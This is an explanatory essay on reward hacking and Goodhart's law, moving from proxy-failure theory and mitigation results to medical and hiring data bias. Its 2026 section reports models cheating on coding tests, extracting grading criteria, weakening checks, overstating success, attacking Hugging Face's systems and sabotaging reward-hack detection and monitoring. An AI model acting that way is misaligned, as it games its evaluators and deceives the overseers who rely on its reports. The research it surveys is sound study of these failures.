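At the start of training, the agent can neither finish the race nor exploit the lagoon. Once it steers well enough to get halfway round the course, it hits about 10 targets and earns 1,000 points. When it can finish, it earns 2,000. Up to then, its score rises as its racing improves, so anyone watching the score would conclude that the proxy works. But the next improvement, from 2,000 to 2,400, requires giving up the race for the lagoon, so an agent too weak to discover the lagoon would race better.

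The obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. With a bonus of 500 points, finishing earns 2,500, which is 100 more than circling in the lagoon for three minutes. If the episode is lengthened to six minutes, finishing still earns 2,500 because it ends the race, but a boat in the lagoon has time for 16 laps and earns 4,800. Circling earns 800 points a minute, so in an episode of *T* minutes the bonus has to exceed 800*T* − 2,000 for finishing to earn more. That threshold is 400 points for three minutes and 2,800 for six.

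Awarding points for each target only once would be a better fix, since the lagoon would then yield 300 points no matter how long the episode lasted. But the designers would have to know about the lagoon to think of this, and there may be other loopholes like it.

The boat's behaviour is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Reward hacking is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control.

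### Four ways for a measure to fail

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together. Below, *G* is the value of the goal and *M* is the value of the measure, or proxy.

**Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some random error *N*, so *M* = *G* + *N*. Anyone who picks options with a high *M* picks partly for a high *G* and partly for a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If *G* and *N* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero, the expected value of the goal is

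E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an option that measures 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that measures 6 is worth 3.

Someone who expected 4 and got 2 will be disappointed, but the option that measures 6 is still the better choice, and the one that measures 8 is better again. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if this were the only mechanism, the goal would always rise with the proxy. Pursuing the proxy harder can make the result worse only if the errors behave differently or another mechanism is involved.

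Errors have a different effect when they are occasionally enormous. Suppose that *G* mostly lies between −3 and 3 and that the measure is usually exact, but for one option in a thousand a fault adds 100. An option that measures 3 is worth 3, but one that measures about 100 owes its score to the fault and is worth nothing on average. Picking the highest score is therefore no better or worse than picking at random, and it loses everything that moderate selection would have gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure further is merely useless and "strong" when it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large gaps are.

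In the **extremal** case, the measure tracks the goal in the range where people observed it, but selection pushes the system out of that range. Suppose the goal is *G* = *M* − 0.05*M*², where *M* is the measure, and people have only seen values of *M* between 0 and 2. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.2, so increasing *M* always seems to improve *G*. But *G* peaks at 5 when *M* is 10, falls to 0 when *M* is 20, and reaches −15 when *M* is 30. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for.

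A **causal** failure occurs when somebody acts on the system and the action breaks the link between measure and goal. In the simplest case, a teacher changes the grades in the register, which raises *M* without improving learning. In a subtler case, scores on two tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, students differ less in that skill, and one score becomes a poorer guide to the other. The link may break even when planners understand the system perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. The asthma rule in the pneumonia study is also a causal failure, because acting on it would have changed the patients' treatment.

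In the **adversarial** case, other people or agents respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If the bounty is 10 and raising a snake costs 2, a breeder makes a profit of 8 on each snake without reducing the number in the wild.

The boat is mainly an extremal case, because the agent's search led to a way of playing that no racer would have used. It is not an adversarial case, since nobody was working against OpenAI.

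### Is any proxy safe to maximise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that can be pursued harder without ever making the result worse. They found that hardly any exist under their strict definition.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy can choose at random with set probabilities. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect. Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy reward with a *true reward*, an imaginary function that scores the intended goal perfectly. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

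*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the outcome worse. The two reward functions are *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two functions are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner, so it is sometimes safe for a proxy to leave out something the owner values.

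That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic scores 0.5 on the proxy on average and is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner. Switching to a policy that always cleans only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the value to the owner to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant, so that every policy scores the same, or if both rank all policies in exactly the same order. An agent can't learn anything from a constant proxy, and a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does is as good as the true reward itself.

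The proof is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start to choose a policy and then follow it throughout. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Take one policy that is best on both and another that is worst on both. Varying the weight of a coin toss between them gives a continuous scale of policies from worst to best. Any other policy has the same proxy reward as some point on this scale and the same true reward as some point, possibly a different one. If the two points differ, a policy halfway between them scores higher than the other policy on one function and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the functions are unhackable. If the points never differ, both functions rank all policies the same way. The conclusion also holds for agents that cannot remember a coin toss, but the proof is longer.

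The theorem does not cover every restricted set of policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. The robot's choices without coin tosses are one such set. But the theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

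The theorem also does not predict that training will go wrong. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. For example, a policy that solves climate change could score badly on a dishwashing agent's proxy, but the agent won't come across that policy by accident. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

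### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy that works for some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. For example, in a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally.

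Their definition counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that come up under a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. This excludes measures that never had anything to do with the goal. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on that proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy, so a merely mediocre result does not count. In the traffic simulation, the trained cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up and raised the average speed, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

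The definition also suggests a remedy. Human drivers almost never stop for good on a slip road, so the agent earned its extra reward in situations where nobody had reason to trust the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a proxy with correlation *r*,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²))

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The term *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's mix. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a *χ*² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the agent departs further from the reference policy to obtain the same proxy gain, with a *χ*² of 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise. The agent should therefore maximise its proxy reward minus a penalty for departing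 from the reference policy.

Developers of chat models already use a similar penalty. It usually compares the probabilities of individual actions and uses a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour less severely. Comparing only actions can miss large differences in their effects. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

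Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, *χ*² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
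| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did worse than the reference policy every time without a penalty and better every time with the *χ*² penalty, although in the pandemic simulation the penalty recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. An agent that has to stay close to familiar behaviour cannot discover a much better policy that looks unfamiliar.

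The results somewhat overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because the table uses the strength of each penalty that gave the most true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on the correlation *r*, which the designer would have to estimate. The method also needs a decent reference policy. In a talk about the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) described the reference policy as standing for the behaviour the designer had in mind or the data behind a learned reward. For the boat, the reference policy could be based on people racing, and the penalty would then reduce the reward for staying in the lagoon.

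### Curves and jumps in 2022

Two studies from 2022 measured how results change as optimisation gets stronger. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied language models optimised against reward models, which stand in for human raters. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on the labels as proxies, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

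They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates *n* replies to each request and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the original model's behaviour and the optimised behaviour. The gold reward *R* then followed

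best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* formula has the same shape as the invented extremal example above. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data with up to 1,000 replies per request and then checked it with up to 60,000, where it still held.

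*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional error, which slows the gain in gold reward, and attributes the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal error. For instance, if longer replies were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

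A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not increase the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. This fits with the table, where the KL penalty prevented a bad outcome for the chat model, as stopping early would also have done. But to stop at the peak, a team needs to detect it using a second score that is never used in training.

Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements during optimisation should help more. According to the formula, splitting the same distance into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Their experiment also does not account for any gap between the gold model's scores and real people's judgements.

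Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent's ability instead. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic task, small models let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car at the junction, which a designer could not have predicted from the small models' results. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

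These nine cases hint that giving the right considerations the wrong weights is safer than measuring the wrong quantity, but they are too few to establish it. Four proxies had only wrong weights, and one of them led to a fall. Four others replaced one consideration with another, such as journey time with speed, and three of them led to a fall. The last proxy measured speed only near the junction, and it also led to a fall.

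The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise any faster than one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes in detail. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### The evidence in 2026

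That warning now looks justified. Developers have moved much of their training to tasks with rewards a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this narrows the problem without removing it. Its hypothesis is that every evaluator reduces a complex goal to a simple score, so very different behaviours receive the same score, and strong optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with an invented explanation. The hypothesis fits the recent cases well.

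The most convenient collection of those cases is Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. It describes models that cheat on tests, meaning that they get credit in ways the test's designers meant to rule out:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding benchmark, for example by extracting the grading criteria from the testing software.
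- Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.
- In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in order to cheat.

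Telling a model not to cheat has not reliably stopped it from cheating. In one METR test from 2025, a model reward hacked 80 percent of the time both with the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat." When METR asked it to use methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95 percent.

These percentages cannot be combined into a general rate. One is a share of attempts and another a share of successes, Cursor used a model as the judge, and several of the tests were unusually hard or easy to exploit. The review's closest thing to evidence from ordinary use comes from Transluce, a research organisation that examined real programming sessions. It found that models often overstated their success and weakened checks, and it rated nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe.

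The studies also disagree on whether more capable models reward hack more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking among more capable models. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found large differences between models, and some that behaved well on standard tasks began to hack on harder versions. There is better evidence that reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated. The early cases were simple exploits found by chance during training, like the boat's, whereas recent models write out plans for getting past the grader and often look for another route when developers block one.

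Reward hacking can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in that setup.

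### From reward hacking to other misconduct

In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also start to behave worse elsewhere. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model extra training text that described ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a code that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

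At about the point when the model learned to cheat on coding tasks, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing them. It became more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do these things. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12 percent of attempts.

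The researchers had supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Still, the tasks were real, and other developers' training tasks have had similar flaws. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training before a crash in July 2026 revealed what they were doing. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models had found a new way to use the same system.

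Anthropic's researchers tried several remedies. Training with human feedback made the model behave well in casual conversation but not on more complex tasks, which could easily mislead a developer who tested it mostly by chatting. Preventing the cheating worked where it was possible. The most surprising remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable. This reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model trained to cheat against instructions also learns to disregard instructions, while a model with permission does not, but Rogero describes the reasons as poorly understood. Inoculation prompting doesn't improve the original proxy, and later work has found gaps in the method, including misconduct that appears only with particular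 cues. The Anthropic researchers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

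## How can accurate records of the past teach the wrong lesson?

Reward hacking requires a system that searches for ways to raise its score. The pneumonia models learned a dangerous pattern without any such search.

Training data are *biased* when they differ systematically from the facts the system's use requires, so data can be biased even if every record is accurate. The asthma rule is a good first example because a few lines of arithmetic reproduce it.

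### The asthma rule in numbers

The numbers here are invented.

| | Share in intensive care | Death rate there | Share in ordinary care | Death rate there | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | 95% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 6.25% |
| Other patients | 10% | 5% | 90% | 12% | 11.3% |

The overall death rates are averages weighted by the share of patients who received each kind of care. The rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.25 percent for asthmatics and 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 12 = 11.3 percent for the others. A model trained only on who had asthma and who died will predict that asthmatics have a little over half the risk of other patients. If everyone received ordinary care, 30 percent of asthmatics and 12 percent of the others would die, so asthmatics would have two and a half times the risk.

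Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, call the treatment policy a *confounding factor*, one that influences both sides of an association and so distorts it. (A strict statistician might object that intensive care is a step on the path from asthma to survival. The practical trouble is the same.)

Let *x* be a patient's features, *T* the care the patient received, and *Y* = 1 if the patient died. The records allow a model to estimate the risk under the existing treatment policy:

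P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = Σₜ P(*T* = *t* | *x*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *T* = *t*)

The doctor at the admissions desk needs the risk if the patient goes home:

P(*Y*(home) = 1 | *x*)

where *Y*(home) is what would happen to this patient at home, whatever care the patient actually got. The first formula contains the doctors' habits, in the term P(*T* = *t* | *x*), and the second does not. If doctors had sent only half the asthmatics to intensive care, the asthmatics' recorded death rate would have been 17.5 percent, and the same disease would have looked dangerous.

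More records of the same kind cannot close the gap, because they only bring the estimate closer to 6.25 percent, while the death rate under ordinary care is 30 percent. With 1,000 asthmatics in the data, the observed death rate would typically differ from 6.25 percent by about 0.8 of a percentage point, and with a million it would differ by about 0.02. The real Pittsburgh data had a worse version of this problem than the example, because they covered only hospital patients.

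A better predictor doesn't help either. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a study of how a rational decision maker learns from a model's predictions, gives a compact example in which a patient's outcome is

*Y* = *X* + *N* × *A* + noise

*X* is a feature, *A* is the amount of treatment and *N* is the effect of each unit. The best possible prediction from *X* alone is *X* plus *N* times the average amount of treatment that past patients received. A treatment that adds 2 points per unit, given at an average of half a unit, therefore leads to the same prediction as one that adds 1 point per unit, given at an average of one unit. In the paper's example, a decision maker who sees a perfectly calibrated prediction but is wrong about that past average abandons a treatment that works. The same decision maker keeps the treatment if told the true average.

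### Three repairs and their faults

Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair a neural network that has learned the asthma rule. Each removes the rule without replacing it with a correct risk estimate.

A team could retrain the network without the asthmatic patients. With no data on asthma, the network would give an asthmatic the same prediction as a patient without asthma whose other features were the same. In the invented example, that prediction would be about 11.3 percent, which is better than 6.25 percent but still far below 30 percent. This repair is safe only if doctors make decisions about asthmatics without using the model.

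The team could instead keep the patients and delete the asthma feature. The asthmatics' low death rate would still be in the data, and the network could partly recover it from other features in the Pittsburgh records, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. Suppose that one patient in ten has asthma, that half of asthmatics and 5 percent of other patients wheeze, and that wheezing makes no difference to the risk. Patients who wheeze will then have a recorded death rate of 8.6 percent, against 11.0 percent for those who don't. The network would learn that wheezing is protective, and would apply this to wheezing patients who have never had asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that when features are removed from their own models and the models are retrained, the effects of the remaining correlated features will change. In the talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana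 (2017) told developers to keep potentially offending features in the model. In a readable model, the asthma term then absorbs most of the pattern and an expert can edit it, though the expert still has to find the right value.

The third repair is to relabel every asthmatic as having died. A network trained on these labels would certainly send asthmatics to hospital. But as Caruana and colleagues admit, this repair confuses needing care with dying. The predicted risk for an asthmatic would be close to 100 percent, so an asthmatic with a mild infection would rank above a gravely ill patient without asthma. A doctor with one intensive care bed left could not use that ranking to decide who should get it.

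### What causal estimation has to assume

If the records include each patient's care, the team can compare patients who received the same care. In the example, 30 percent of asthmatics in ordinary care died, compared with 12 percent of the other patients in ordinary care, so the comparison reveals the asthmatics' higher risk. This works only because the example assumes that doctors chose at random which asthmatics received ordinary care.

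Suppose instead that half of all asthmatics have severe pneumonia and half have mild pneumonia. In ordinary care, 50 percent of the severe cases and 10 percent of the mild cases would die, so the average is still 30 percent. Out of 1,000 asthmatics, doctors leave 50 in ordinary care, sensibly choosing mild cases, and five of them die. The records now show a death rate of 10 percent for asthmatics in ordinary care, lower than the 12 percent for other patients, so the comparison still supports the asthma rule.

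To correct for this, the team needs a record of severity, *s*. It can then estimate the death rate at each level of severity and weight the results by how common each level is among all asthmatics:

P(*Y*(home) = 1 | *x*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *x*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *s*, *T* = home)

Suppose ordinary care replaces home, and that 40 of the 50 patients were mild cases, of whom 4 died, and 10 were severe, of whom 5 died. The raw death rate is 18 percent. Weighting the death rates for mild and severe cases equally gives the correct rate, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 percent.

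The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of care and the chance of death, including anything a doctor noticed at the bedside but might not have written down. We cannot confirm this from the data. The second is that every kind of care included some patients of every kind. If all 50 patients in ordinary care had been mild cases, the formula would still have needed a death rate for severe cases in ordinary care, and there would have been no patients to estimate it from. Even in the example where the method worked, the estimate for severe cases was based on only ten people.

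In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend models of this kind, which predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. They also concede that the assumption about unrecorded causes may not hold, or may hold at one hospital but not at another.

Random allocation would remove the need for that assumption, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how ill the patient looks. But Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. In the invented example, if a trial sent 500 asthmatics to intensive care and 500 to ordinary care, we would expect 25 deaths in the intensive care group and 150 in the ordinary care group. Doctors who already believe that asthma is dangerous could not justify running it. Existing trials don't always provide the missing data either. Chen and colleagues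 cite an estimate that 94 percent of adult asthmatics would not have qualified for the trials that set the standard for asthma treatment.

### Past decisions as labels

The label in the pneumonia data recorded a fact about the patient. Many datasets instead record people's decisions, and a model trained on those decisions learns the habits of the people who made them.

The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Reuters reported in October 2018, from interviews with people familiar with the project, that a team began work in 2014 on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and each learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down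 résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they might still have sorted candidates by sex in other ways. This is the same problem as with wheezing, but with 50,000 features instead of 46. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

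Reuters gave no error rates and did not say exactly what the models had learned to predict, so the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The usual account, that the labels were Amazon's own hiring decisions, is a reasonable inference. If it is right, asking the perfect-score question before training would have exposed the problem. A model with a perfect score would have made the same choices as Amazon's recruiters over the previous ten years, which would be useful only if those choices were good.

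### People missing from the data

A model's training data can also have accurate labels but too few examples of some of the people the model will be used on. Chen and colleagues describe a model of acute kidney injury that used the records of 703,782 adults. Only 6.38 percent of the patients in its training data were women, and it performed worse on women than on men.

Training does this without any malice in the data, because the objective usually adds up errors over all the records. If women made up 6 percent of the records, and the model were wrong about 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women (invented figures), its overall error rate would be 10.6 percent. Halving the women's error rate would lower the overall rate by only 0.6 of a percentage point, so getting women right does little to improve the objective. Chen and colleagues add that training on a more balanced dataset first and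 then on the unbalanced one is not a simple fix.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the problem famous. Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Those products are long gone. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (about 80 percent in one and 86 percent in another), so they assembled a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

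Overall, the products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 for Face++ and 34.7 for IBM. In a second test, published in 2019, the rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5, 4.1 and 17.0 percent respectively, which showed that the technology could do better. The most likely cause of the errors is unbalanced training data, given how unbalanced the public test sets were, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so their study did not establish the cause.

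### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold where the model is used. John Zech and colleagues documented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They trained neural networks on images from some of these institutions and tested them on images from the others.

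About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH X-rays, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from is enough to make a good guess at the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, would achieve an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. Possible clues included the small metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

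A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. In three of the study's five comparisons, networks did significantly worse at an outside hospital. Some of the drop may come from real differences between patients or scanners rather than the shortcut. But testing on held-out data from the original hospitals could not have revealed the problem, because the cues that identified each hospital were just as useful there as in training.

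A model can also use doctors' behaviour as a shortcut. Chen and colleagues mention a large study in which facts about the process of care, such as which tests doctors had ordered, predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. A model that relies on such facts may seem perceptive when its predictions mostly reflect what the doctor already suspected.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a clinician's action matches the patient's true condition 90 percent of the time in one group of patients and 60 percent in another. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups learns to predict the condition with 75 percent confidence whenever the clinician has acted. Its predictions are correct for 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. For the second group, its average squared error is 0.2625,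 slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50 percent for everyone. Such a model is least useful for the patients whom clinicians already judge less accurately. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism and does not claim that deployed models work this way.

### Outcomes seen only for those selected

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends them the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. This is called the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, since the decision-maker may have acted on information missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court.

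In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied the problem using 554,689 bail decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74 percent of the defendants. The researchers trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, to see whether it would choose better than the judges. Court records showed what released defendants did next, so the researchers could check the model's decisions to jail people the judges had released, but not its decisions to release people the judges had jailed.

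The researchers got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach judges more or less at random. They started with the defendants released by the lenient judges, had the model pick the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. This comparison uses only outcomes that are on record, and the model did better than the stricter judges. In a fuller simulation, the researchers estimated that the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. That estimate depends on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved. The comparison of judges needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed.

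The problem can be more severe in medicine. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect no recovery, nobody finds out whether they were right. One response is to have experts judge what would have happened, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does for neurological prognosis. This supplies the missing labels, but those labels are again human judgements.

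### Predictions that change later data

Before a model is in use, people make the decisions that shape the records. After that, the model's predictions influence those decisions, and later records include the results.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer clinic. The clinic gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life and wants to spare those who won't benefit. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only patients with good prospects. Because patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the clinic now withholds treatment from the patients who benefited from it and still treats those who didn't.

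A hypothetical example shows how the harm could go unnoticed. Half the patients have slow tumours, and 60 percent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 percent survive with radiotherapy and 20 percent without. While the fast group receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC, the clinic's standard measure of accuracy, is 0.60. When the clinic stops giving that group radiotherapy, survival in the group drops to 20 percent. The additional deaths double the survival gap between the two groups, which raises the AUC to 0.71.

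A calibration check would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted 40 percent survival in the fast group and only 20 percent survived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on newer data. The retrained model will predict 20 percent, which will match the records but include the harm in the baseline.

Balcarcel and colleagues follow a similar hypothetical case through several rounds. Doctors withhold ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, from anyone whose chance of survival a model puts below 10 percent. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient gets no ECMO and dies. After several years without ECMO for such patients, the retrained model puts their chance at 0 percent. The data would not show any improvement in the machines during those years.

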